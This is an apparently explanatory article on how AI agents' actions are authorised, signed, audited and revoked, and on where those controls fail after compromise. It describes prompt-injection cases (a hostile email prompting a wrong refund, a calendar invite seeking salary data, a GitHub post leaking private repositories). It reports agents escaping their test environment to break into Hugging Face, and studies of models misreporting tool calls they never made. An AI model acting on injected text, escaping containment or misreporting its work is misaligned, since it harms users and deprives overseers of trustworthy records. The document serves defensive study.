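# Signed action records, replay defence and revocation for AI agents, and where they fail after a compromise

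## Agents, credentials and the kinds of compromise

An AI agent is a program, driven by an AI model, that takes actions through tools or network requests. It may look up an order, send an email, change a database record or move money. The service receiving the request will usually carry it out only if it includes a credential, which is data showing that the sender has permission. Controlling agents therefore depends heavily on controlling their credentials.

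Three mechanisms make an agent's actions accountable and stoppable. Signed records show who took an action and with what authority. Replay checks distinguish a new request from a captured copy of one that the service has already accepted. Revocation declares a credential invalid before it expires, so that services can tell whether the agent is still trusted. All three come from ordinary computer security and depend on keys and machines that an attacker may take over. What they still guarantee after that matters in practice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly with credentials that other organisations had left exposed.

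### How an agent acts

An agent's model does not execute operations itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, a developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs and outputs, and the model emits a structured request for one of them. Other code, the runtime, runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where it can affect the model's next request. Some tools run inside the developer's own application, while others, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. The location matters because whoever operates the runtime usually holds the credentials and writes the logs.

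One example will serve throughout. An online shop runs a refund agent that acts for a named employee, Helen Marsh in customer service. The agent may refund up to $200 per refund through a payments tool, and it can start sub-agents, for instance one that checks whether a parcel has come back. A customer writes in that a $140 lamp arrived broken. The refund then goes through five steps:

1. The runtime gives the model the customer's message and the list of tools.
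2. The model emits a request to call the payments tool with an order number and the amount, $140.
3. The runtime attaches the agent's credential and sends the request to the payments service.
4. The payments service checks the credential, finds that it covers a refund of this size and pays the money out.
5. The runtime returns the result to the model, which drafts a reply to the customer.

The payments service receives only a request and a credential, not the complaint or the model's reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that someone has to decide on permission at this point, for each call, because the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. The review treats the model's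 output only as an input to that decision.

In standard terms, Marsh is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The shop's login service is the issuer, which creates and signs the agent's credential. The payments service is a verifier, which checks the credential before allowing the action. Some companies also place a gateway in front of their tools. The gateway is a verifier too, and may keep a local copy of each agent's permissions. When the refund agent passes work to a sub-agent, the grants from Marsh to the agent and from the agent to the sub-agent form a delegation chain. Surapani and colleagues hold that authority should narrow at each link. The sub-agent that checks parcels, for example, needs to read shipping records but not to issue refunds.

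Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and outside services. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that its trust relationships may cross several systems and organisations. The number of tools is also growing quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public MCP repositories.

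### Hashes, signatures and shared keys

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Under the standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it must be infeasible to find two messages with the same hash, and any change to a message will almost certainly change the hash. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* points out that a hash alone is weak protection against a deliberate forger, who can alter the data and compute a new hash.

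A public-key signature guards against forgery with two related keys. The signer hashes the message and uses a private key, which nobody else holds, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message has not changed since. The scheme's security depends on keeping the private key secret, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires every signer to do.

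A shared-key authentication code, usually called a message authentication code (MAC), does a similar job to a signature but uses a single secret key that both sides hold. The sender computes the code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. A MAC is faster than a signature, but anyone who can check a code can also make one.

That last property determines which of the two is useful as evidence. Suppose the shop and the payments service share a key, and a month later they disagree about whether the agent ever asked for a certain refund. Either of them could have computed the code on the disputed request, so an outside auditor cannot tell from the code which one did. A signature made with a key that only the agent's side holds would settle that question. Shared-key methods also need many more keys. NIST calculates that 1,000 parties who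 all deal with one another need 499,500 shared keys, one for every two parties, but only 1,000 key pairs for each purpose if they use public-key methods.

A valid signature identifies only a key. Linking that key to Helen Marsh or to the shop requires a separate directory or register, as Microsoft's developer lesson *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts* explains.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

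Many online services issue credentials under OAuth, a framework that lets one program use an account at another service without the account's password. The program presents a token, a string that stands for a particular permission. The basic kind is a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any holder can use without proving possession of a key. In the paper's sample exchange, the token is valid for 3,600 seconds, so a thief who copied it at the start could use it for an hour.

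A key-bound token works only with a signature from a particular private key, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one version. The agent's runtime creates a key pair and sends the issuer the public key, along with a signed proof that it holds the private one. The issuer ties the token to that public key. With every later request, the runtime signs a fresh proof that covers the type of request, the web address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service may also require a nonce, a one-time value that it picks. The service then checks the signature and confirms that the token is tied to the key that made it.

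However, the proof does not cover the body of the request. If the refund agent sends the order number and amount there, as a payments service would normally expect, the signature covers the address of the service but not the $140. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest of the request, although they allow extensions that sign more of it. A proof of this kind is therefore evidence that the sender held the key, but poor evidence of what the sender asked for.

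Agents still mostly use weaker credentials than these. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools over the protocol. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. A static key is a bearer secret that may never expire, so the one-hour limit in the OAuth example does not apply to it. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. Both sets of figures describe public code, and private company deployments may be better or worse.

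### Five kinds of compromise

An attacker can compromise the refund agent by getting a misleading sentence into a customer's email or by stealing the issuer's signing key, but a defence that works against one attack may be worthless against the other. The following sections therefore test each mechanism against five kinds of compromise, set out here in order of what the attacker controls.

**The agent's input.** In prompt injection, the attacker controls some of the text the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. This can change the agent's instructions without exposing its keys. For example, a message to the shop might lead the model to refund an order that nobody has complained about. The payments service has no grounds to refuse the request, because it comes from the right machine with a valid credential and is under the $200 limit. The permission limits the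 size of a refund but does not specify which complaint justifies it. Surapani and colleagues class this as a form of the confused deputy problem, an old term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Ganesan describes a 2025 incident outside the laboratory in which a malicious post in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The damage was much worse than necessary because the agent's token covered every repository the user could access. Signing the action would not have prevented it. Microsoft warns developers that a signed record of an action is still accurate even if the action began with a manipulated prompt.

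**A copy of its token.** Here the attacker has only the token. Tokens can leak through logs, and Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 that a token placed in a web address would very likely end up in one. If the refund agent uses a bearer token, the thief can send refunds from any computer until the token expires or the issuer revokes it, and the payments service can't tell the thief from the agent by the token alone. If the token is key-bound, the copy is useless without the key. By Ganesan's account, the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 stole long-lived bearer tokens that developers use to publish software packages, then used them to publish itself inside the victims' own packages.

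An attacker who has the agent's **private key** as well as its token can produce new proofs at will, so binding the token to the key no longer protects it. If the agent signs its own action records, the attacker can also sign false ones, and no mathematical check can distinguish them from real ones. These keys are often stored in ordinary files. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software package for developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. According to Ganesan, any local program on those machines could read the tokens and keys on disk.

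Secure hardware can hold a private key so that software cannot copy it, but malicious code inside the agent's own program can still get signatures from the hardware. Fett and colleagues consider it unlikely that their protocol could defend against this threat in a web browser. They add that such code could prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the service requires a nonce that the attacker cannot predict. Without a copy of the key, an attacker generally has to keep access to the machine to continue signing.

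**The host that runs the agent and records its actions.** The attacker now controls the machine on which the agent runs and the runtime writes its logs. The attacker therefore controls the agent's input, its tokens and the use of its keys. The attacker can also invent records, change them or stop the logging, so the host's own logs are weak evidence of what happened once it has been compromised.

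One response is to move the keys and the record-keeping out of the agent's reach. Ganesan proposes a separate program, backed by secure hardware, that signs on the agent's behalf and records every action it approves or refuses. The proposal addresses malicious code running with ordinary user rights. It does not cover an attacker with administrator rights on a developer's machine, who could switch the program off, although Ganesan argues that this would leave a provable gap in the record. The proposal has not been fully implemented, so the argument is untested.

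**The issuer's signing key.** An issuer signs credentials so that verifiers can accept them without contacting it each time. Whoever steals the signing key can make new credentials that pass the same check, such as a token for the refund agent with a limit of $200,000, or one for an agent that does not exist. Revoking the real agent's token does not invalidate these. Jones and Hardt list forged tokens among the threats to any such system and recommend a signature or an authentication code against them, but that protection fails when the signing key is stolen. They also allow a token that contains only an unguessable reference. A stolen signing key would not be enough to forge one of those, but the service may have to look up the reference with the issuer.

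Ganesan leaves a compromised issuer out of scope. This is the widest of the five kinds of compromise, because it affects every agent and service that relies on that issuer, but it does not include all the others. The thief may never have touched the machine that runs the refund agent. Records the agent signed there with its own key would still be sound, as long as auditors did not rely on a credential the thief could have forged to identify the agent's key.

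## Recording which agent acted and on whose authority

Suppose the shop's auditor finds a refund that nobody can explain. Even if the payments service logged it correctly, the auditor can trace it to both the refund agent and Helen Marsh only if the agent's credential identified both of them. OAuth token exchange is a standard way to put two identities into one token. Newer designs also have each agent in a delegation chain sign for the authority it passes on.

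### Two identities in one token

Many OAuth tokens are sets of named fields, called claims, which the issuer signs together. The subject claim, `sub`, identifies the person whose authority the request uses. The actor claim, `act`, identifies the program using that authority. In a token exchange, the refund agent sends the issuer a subject token, which represents Marsh, and an actor token, which proves the agent's identity. The issuer checks both tokens and, if it decides that this agent may act for Marsh, signs a new token containing both claims.

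The issuer can base that decision on a `may_act` claim in Marsh's token, which lists the agent as allowed to act for her. Another option is to ask her. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has an application identify the specific agent when it asks for access. Marsh then consents to that agent as well as to the application around it.

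In the case of the broken lamp, the refund agent starts a sub-agent, the parcel checker, to find out whether the lamp has come back. Each program has its own credential. With two exchanges, the three tokens might look like this:

| Field | Marsh's token | Refund agent's token | Parcel checker's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh |
| Actor (`act`) | None | Refund agent | Parcel checker, with the refund agent nested inside as the earlier actor |
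| Intended recipient (`aud`) | Login service | Payments and shipping services | Shipping service |
| Permission | Refund up to $500; read and edit shipping records | Refund up to $200; read shipping records | Read the shipping record for order 4471 |
| Lifetime | 8 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

Basic OAuth permissions are short labels such as `files.read`, so they could not express the $200 limit or the order number. Surapani and colleagues point to Rich Authorization Requests, a later extension that adds structured details of this kind.

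When the parcel checker asks for the record, the shipping service makes five checks:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature and confirms that the token has not expired.
2. It confirms that the token lists the shipping service as the intended recipient.
3. If the token is key-bound, it checks the sender's proof that it holds the key.
4. It decides whether the parcel checker may act for Marsh here. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), another proposal, bases this decision on the subject and the outermost actor as a pair.
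5. It compares the request with the permission, which covers reading one record.

If hostile text leads the parcel checker to request a refund instead, the payments service will reject the token at the second check.

The nested entry for the refund agent is less dependable because the shipping service must rely on the issuer to report it accurately. Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. One issuer might keep the refund agent in the token while another drops it. The narrowing in the table isn't automatic. Surapani and colleagues found no built-in way to narrow authority from one hop to the next in a typical MCP deployment with OAuth, so the shop would have to enforce it through its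 login service's policy.

### Chains that each agent signs

Alternatively, each holder of authority can sign a narrower grant for the next. The login service signs a grant that allows the holder of the refund agent's key to refund up to $200 and read shipping records for Marsh. The refund agent then uses its private key to sign a second grant, which allows the holder of the parcel checker's key to read order 4471 for five minutes. The parcel checker signs its request and sends it with both grants.

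The shipping service needs only the login service's public key in advance. It uses that key to verify the first grant, which contains the refund agent's public key. It then uses the refund agent's key to verify the second grant, which contains the parcel checker's key, and uses the parcel checker's key to verify the request. The shipping service does not have to contact the login service, and neither did the refund agent when it created the parcel checker's grant.

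The service must also check that authority did not grow as it was delegated. It can accept a request only if both grants allow it and neither has expired. If a refund agent whose own grant is limited to $200 signed a grant for $5,000, the recipient could still refund no more than $200. Biscuit, a token format that Surapani and colleagues review, works similarly. A holder can add blocks to a token, but those blocks can only narrow the token's permissions.

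Other designs use signed hops mainly as a record. In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, also covered in their review, the chain starts with the human's authorisation at the beginning of a session, and each agent adds a signed entry. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding such signatures to exchanged tokens. Each agent signs a statement confirming that it took part and identifying the target it authorised, and a hash chain links the statements.

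These checks work only if everyone describes permissions the same way. A courier company that receives a grant to "read complaint orders" can't tell whether that is narrower than "read open orders" unless it knows how the shop defines both. Surapani and colleagues consider this lack of a shared vocabulary the main obstacle to checking that authority has narrowed across systems.

### What the final verifier can see

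Token exchange also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Marsh. According to an IETF draft, such tokens remain valid under the standard. The shipping service would log that Marsh read order 4471, whether she opened it herself or an agent did. The three designs give the service different evidence:

| Design | Parties the shipping service can see | Evidence for them |
|---|---|---|
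| Impersonation | Marsh | The issuer's signature |
| Delegation | Marsh and the parcel checker, sometimes also the refund agent | The issuer's signature, for every name |
| Signed chain | Marsh, the refund agent and the parcel checker, with the limits each agent passed on | The issuer's signature on the first grant, then each agent's own signature |

The designs also fail differently after a compromise. If a thief steals a bearer token, the log records his requests under Marsh's name or the parcel checker's. In the signed chain, the thief would also need the parcel checker's private key. A thief with the refund agent's private key could sign grants to new agents of his own, but only within the $200 limit and until the first grant expires. An attacker who controls a host that runs both agents can sign for both and produce a chain that looks complete.

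Theft of the issuer's key is worse. In the first two designs, the thief can write any names into a token. The simple signed chain doesn't prevent this either, because the verifier gets the refund agent's key from the issuer's first grant, where the thief could substitute his own. In McGuinness's proposal, verifiers obtain the agents' keys through trust established beforehand, so a thief with only the issuer's key would still lack the refund agent's signature.

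Disclosing more of the chain reduces privacy, and an outside courier may not need to know how the shop organises its agents. Krishnan and colleagues therefore propose versions that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor.

### Adopted drafts and individual proposals

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. If a working group adopts it, the group takes over its development, but the draft can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard. Working groups have not yet adopted most of the work on agent delegation.

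In June 2026, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, the document list of the IETF's OAuth working group, listed three adopted drafts that bear on delegation. The most advanced, on carrying identity and authorization across organisations, had been approved for publication subject to a revision. A second lets an application reach another company's service through a login provider that the service already trusts. The third, on transaction tokens, was in the group's final review. According to IETF minutes, participants at a July meeting described those tokens as limited to one trust domain, a set of systems under common control.

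The same list had 46 related documents, nearly all individual proposals. They included the actor profile, the verifiable actor chains of Krishnan and colleagues, and a design for tokens whose permissions narrow at each hop. McGuinness submitted the signed hop proofs as another individual draft in July. The group had therefore not adopted most of the parts that would let a verifier check a whole chain of agents.

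Standards work on agent identity has moved further. A separate group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), develops ways for running programs, or workloads, to prove what they are. In June, none of the seven adopted drafts listed in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* was specifically about AI agents. By 9 September, the group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which treats an agent as a kind of workload and applies existing standards to it instead of inventing a protocol. Surapani and colleagues still list this draft as an individual submission because their survey of standards stops at 16 August.

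Disagreement about that approach continued after adoption. At the July meeting, one participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload, citing an agent that has only a client identifier and a shared secret.

The number of proposals has become a problem. At a June meeting, George Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He argued that agents need something more capable than a subject and one actor. Dick Hardt went further, saying that OAuth lacks the right foundation. Others wanted the group to agree on the problem first. In May, the IETF (2026) had put out for comment a draft charter that would make delegation to automated agents part of the OAuth group's official work.

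### Shared credentials

All of these designs assume that each agent has its own credential. Suppose instead that the refund agent, the parcel checker and a marketing agent share one API key, and the payments service logs a $140 refund under that key at 14:02. The entry is accurate and unaltered, but any of the three agents could have sent the request. Signing the log would protect the entry but wouldn't show which agent sent the request. The payments service never received that information, so no later analysis of its log can recover it. The auditor would have to rely on other evidence, such as the runtime's logs, which an attacker on the host could have changed.

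Sub-agents often create this situation. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that started them, so that every request appears to come from the orchestrator. Another participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof that the sender holds a key. Binding a token to a key stops a sub-agent that has only a copied token, but not one that can also get signatures from the orchestrator's key, for example because both run in the same process.

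Even a separate credential for each type of agent may be too coarse. If the shop runs 40 copies of the refund agent under one identifier, the log won't show which copy received the hostile message. This is why Fletcher distinguished identifiers for a class of agent from identifiers for a single instance.

Records often fail to identify the person who authorised the action, too. Surapani and colleagues analysed Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform, and found that every call can be traced to a verified service role but not to a human. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) attributes part of the problem to audit systems that record isolated events without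 the delegation or user intent that connects them.

### A signature and an intention

With separate credentials and a complete chain, the auditor can establish that the refund agent's key signed the request under authority from Marsh, but not that Marsh wanted this refund. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation, the property that someone cannot credibly deny an action. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and existing methods achieve it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. They consider this an open problem because the model's reasoning between the task and the final request leaves no cryptographic record.

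Signatures can't be used to detect prompt injection. A signature s = Sign(k, m) depends only on the private key k and the message m, not on why the model produced m. If hidden text in a customer's email gets the agent to request a refund for order 5120, the runtime will sign that request like any other, and the checks on subject, actor, recipient and amount will all pass.

A narrower permission can still limit the damage. If the agent's permission had covered only order 4471, the payments service would have refused to refund order 5120. But someone has to set that limit without relying on a model that has already read the hostile email.

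Surapani and colleagues describe a stricter approach in which the runtime also tracks where the text behind each request came from. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. A policy check refuses the salary lookup because the user delegated only calendar reading and because the request came from untrusted text, so the check doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack. This is a worked example, not an experiment, and it depends on the check having access to the workflow's history. A check at the email service alone would have only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, and those could belong to an ordinary email.

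They see two ways to narrow the gap between signature and intent. One is to prove formally that an action must fall within the original instruction, which is hard when the instruction is in ordinary language. The other is to ask a person to approve consequential actions. If Marsh signs "refund $140 for order 4471", her signature is much better evidence of her intention than a general grant to handle complaints, though it doesn't prove she read what she signed. People who get too many approval requests are likely to approve them mechanically.

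### Tying a tool call to a human message

Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, takes a middle course. His gateway, aiAuthZ, ties each tool call to the most recently verified human message, without asking the person to approve the call itself. The gateway runs separately from the agent, which cannot read or change its policies or its users' keys. For the refund agent, it would work as follows:

1. Marsh's software computes a shared-key authentication code for each message she sends. The code covers her identifier, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a nonce, which lets the gateway reject a repeated message.
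2. The gateway verifies the code and records the message as the active one for that session. It rejects any other user who tries to join the session.
3. When the agent calls a tool, its runtime must include the active message's identifier. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies that person's permissions.
4. The gateway checks the person's role, then the arguments of the call, such as file paths and recipients, and finally any rate limit. It logs the decision and can supply the secret that the tool needs only after allowing the call.

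A customer who writes "the owner has approved this" gains no authority, because the gateway never takes permission from the text. The active message expires, so the agent can act only for a limited time after a person sends one. This limit suits a chat assistant better than a refund agent that answers emails overnight. Kodathala allows a designated system identity to take the person's place, but the record would then end at that identity instead of at Marsh.

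Kodathala first tested how well models refuse attacks without the gateway. The eight scenarios came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. He ran each scenario five times on each of 15 models and counted it as attempted if the model requested the dangerous action in any run. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal ranged from 100% for Fable 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8, the most expensive, refused half. The models attempted the dangerous action in 44 of 116 model-scenario pairs, and the gateway blocked every attempt, adding at most 0.03 milliseconds to a decision.

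The perfect score shows little about what identity contributes, however, because Kodathala fixed the caller as someone other than the owner and used a policy that reserves the dangerous tools for owners, so the blocks followed directly from the rules. A second comparison, on nine cases from the same study, isolates that contribution better. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. The five it missed were impersonations, in which an outsider asked for something the owner could legitimately request. A version with delegation tokens alone blocked none, since such tokens need a separate policy to judge arguments. Kodathala rebuilt the rival policies himself and did not run the original systems.

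Verifying the sender did not help the gateway stop prompt injection in Kodathala's tests on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for such attacks, because the injected instruction ran under the same user's authority as the real task. The tests used AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models and 20 pairs of task and attack in each condition. No attack succeeded even without a defence. With spotlighting, a common defence that marks untrusted text as such, two of the 20 succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash. None succeeded with the gateway, which blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it did so using a list of known payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models.

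An injection can therefore still work if it stays within Marsh's own permissions, as can a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. The gateway also controls only the tools that go through it. Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes. When he left the runtime's own file, web and command tools on, the model used them and never called the gateway. He recommends disabling the overlapping tools, blocking other network routes and keeping all secrets on the gateway.

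As with all shared-key codes, the gateway's records are also weak evidence for outsiders, because its operator holds every user's key. Kodathala acknowledges this and suggests that each user sign with a private key when an outside adjudicator may have to rely on the record.

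## Signed receipts for single actions

A token identifies the agent and its principal while a service checks a request, but an auditor who comes later needs a lasting record. An action receipt is a signed record of who took a single action, what they called, the input and result, and when it happened. Its value as evidence depends largely on who signs it. Even if every receipt is valid, the set may leave out actions that nobody recorded.

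### A receipt for a $120 refund

Suppose a customer returns a coffee grinder from order 4512, and the refund agent pays back $120. In this version, the shop's runtime makes the receipt:

1. The runtime collects the fields: the agent, the principal, the tool, the outcome and the time.
2. It puts the request and the payments service's reply into canonical form, a fixed way of writing data so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
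3. It hashes each of them and adds the two hashes to the fields.
4. It puts the complete set of fields into canonical form and signs the resulting bytes with its private key.
5. It stores the receipt in a log, and the full request and reply in a separate database.
6. To verify the receipt later, the auditor removes the signature, puts the other fields into canonical form and checks the signature with the runtime's public key. The auditor then hashes the stored request and reply and compares the results with the hashes in the receipt.

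The finished receipt might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
{
  "receipt_id": "r-20931",
  "agent": "refund-agent/copy-17",
  "principal": "helen.marsh",
  "action": "payments.refund",
  "input_hash": "sha256:6d1f...a2",
  "output_hash": "sha256:c40b...9e",
  "outcome": "success",
  "time": "2026-11-12T14:02:09Z",
  "key_id": "shop-runtime-3",
  "signature": "9be2...07"
}
```

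*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions at runtime, also requires the policy decision and the reason for it, any human approval, and the context the session had accumulated by then.

The two checks in step 6 catch different changes:

| Change made after signing | Signature check | Comparison with the stored request |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Matches |
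| Principal in the receipt, from Helen Marsh to a colleague | Fails | Matches |
| Amount in the stored request, from $120 to $190 | Passes | Does not match |
| Amount in the stored request, and the input hash to fit it | Fails | Matches |

*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) includes test data for a similar case. Replacing the user name "alice" with "mallory" invalidates the signature and breaks the link from the next receipt, which contains a hash of the previous one.

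The auditor must get the runtime's public key from a source the forger does not control. Otherwise a forger could write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, therefore forbids verifiers to rely on a key just because it came inside the receipt. The sample code in Microsoft's lesson has this weakness, because its verification function reads the key from the receipt it is checking. The lesson describes its format as following Farley's draft, but its code hashes the canonical bytes again before signing, which the draft also prohibits. A verifier built to the current version of the draft would reject the lesson's receipts for that reason.

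### Why the canonical form matters

JSON, the text format that most receipts use, lets two programs write the same data differently:

```
{"order":"4512","amount_cents":12000}
{"amount_cents": 12000, "order": "4512"}
```

Both lines describe the same refund, but their bytes differ, so their hashes do too. Without a canonical form, a genuine receipt could fail verification just because the auditor's software orders the fields differently. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the field names and removes the spaces. Sahu instead sets a fixed order for the main fields and advises against fractions because programs format them differently, which is why the amount above is in cents.

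The opposite mistake, encoding different records as the same bytes, is more dangerous. If a program simply joined the order number to the amount in dollars, order 4512 for $120 and order 451 for $2,120 would both become 4512120, and a signature on one would also be valid for the other. The security proof in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) depends on different field values always producing different bytes.

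The June version of Farley's draft contradicted itself about which bytes the signature covers, and Michael Msebenzi found the error by building a verifier from the text. The August version still supports two receipt layouts with different signing rules, and a verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject a genuine receipt.

### Signing by the agent

In the simplest design, the agent's own code holds the key and signs a record of what the agent did. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for messages between agents and outside parties. The payments service could keep the signed request as evidence that this agent asked for the refund. According to the paper, signing does not cover harm done outside such messages, and investigators would have to trace that harm by conventional means.

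An attacker who steals the agent's key or controls its host can sign false records of what the agent did. If the model writes the record itself, hostile input alone may be enough to falsify it, because text that leads the model to issue a refund could also lead it to misdescribe that refund. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to agent signing because the code that misbehaves also writes the record.

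*InterSAGE* (2026) moves the key into a kernel, a trusted program that signs on the agent's behalf. The agent's code can't copy the key, so anyone denying a signed action has to claim that the kernel was compromised. But as with secure hardware, malicious code may not need a copy of the key if it can get the kernel to sign what it wants.

### Signing by the runtime

The runtime sees the actual request and reply, so it does not have to rely on the model's description of them. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this to catch models that misreport their own work. For the refund agent, Basu's system, NABAOS, would work like this:

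1. The runtime calls the payments tool and makes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the number of results and key facts such as the amount. It protects the receipt with a shared-key authentication code whose key the model never sees.
2. It gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It also asks the model to label each claim in its reply as, for example, a direct result or an inference, and to cite a receipt.
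3. A checker compares the claims with the receipts. If the model tells the customer that it has refunded $120 and there is no such receipt, or the receipt shows $20, the checker flags the claim.

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Six hundred were clean, and the other 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types. The comparison below is with a classifier that looks for signs of error in the text of the reply.

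| Error in the model's reply | NABAOS | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Claims that a search found nothing when it did | 91.3% | 60% |
| Misstates a fact from the output | 89.1% | 68% |
| Misstates the number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Presents an inference as a direct result | 82.3% | 72% |
| Cites a web source it never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

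NABAOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios, compared with 10% for the classifier, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is 87%. NABAOS has a large advantage over the classifier with either figure.

These results apply to inaccurate models, not dishonest operators. None of the six error types involves someone altering a receipt or stealing its signing key, and Basu excludes key theft from what the system protects against. Basu also acknowledges that the inserted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

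NABAOS receipts are weak evidence for an outside auditor because, as with any shared-key code, checking one requires the same secret key as making one. Basu's text says the authentication code also protects the number of results, but the printed formula covers only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. Under that formula, someone could change a stored count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the code, and an auditor would notice only by checking the tool's original output.

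A runtime or gateway that signs with a private key solves the first problem, but the shop still controls the key. Pipelock, one of the products Figuera surveys, signs in a separate process beside the agent's runtime, which helps if only the agent's process is compromised. A version in which an outside party signs was still only planned.

### Signing by the service that receives the call

Figuera gives the job to the service that the agent calls. The payments service saw the request and paid the money, and neither the agent nor the company hosting it holds the service's key. Figuera's protocol, Sello, also encrypts each receipt so that the service can publish it without exposing the shop's business:

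1. The agent's token contains the shop's public encryption key. The issuer signs the token, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The payments service verifies the token and pays the refund. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key and signs the encrypted package with its own private key.
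4. It submits the package to a public transparency log, an append-only log that gives out proofs that an entry is included.
5. The shop later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the inclusion proof and the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

Creating and verifying receipts takes little computation. On a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. Checking receipts in batches took 0.32 milliseconds per receipt, so 100,000 of them would need about 32 seconds of processor time. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude the network delay of a real log, although a service could submit receipts in the background.

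Getting services to take part is much harder. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that without regulation or commercial pressure, services have no reason to issue receipts. The protocol also cannot detect a service that colludes with the agent's operator to sign false receipts. The encryption does not hide which service signed a receipt or which token it relates to. If the shop loses its decryption key, it can no longer read its past receipts.

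A thief with the issuer's key could forge a token for the refund agent that contains the thief's own encryption key. The payments service would then issue a genuine receipt that only the thief could read. The shop wouldn't find the receipt, because it searches by the hashes of tokens it knows about. Figuera's threat model does not address this problem.

### Two signatures on one receipt

Some designs have two parties sign the same record. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent signs the receipt, and the service that enforces policy then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the decision together. This helps if an attacker has only the agent's key. But if the shop runs both the agent and the service, it holds both keys, and the second signature is of little extra use to an outsider.

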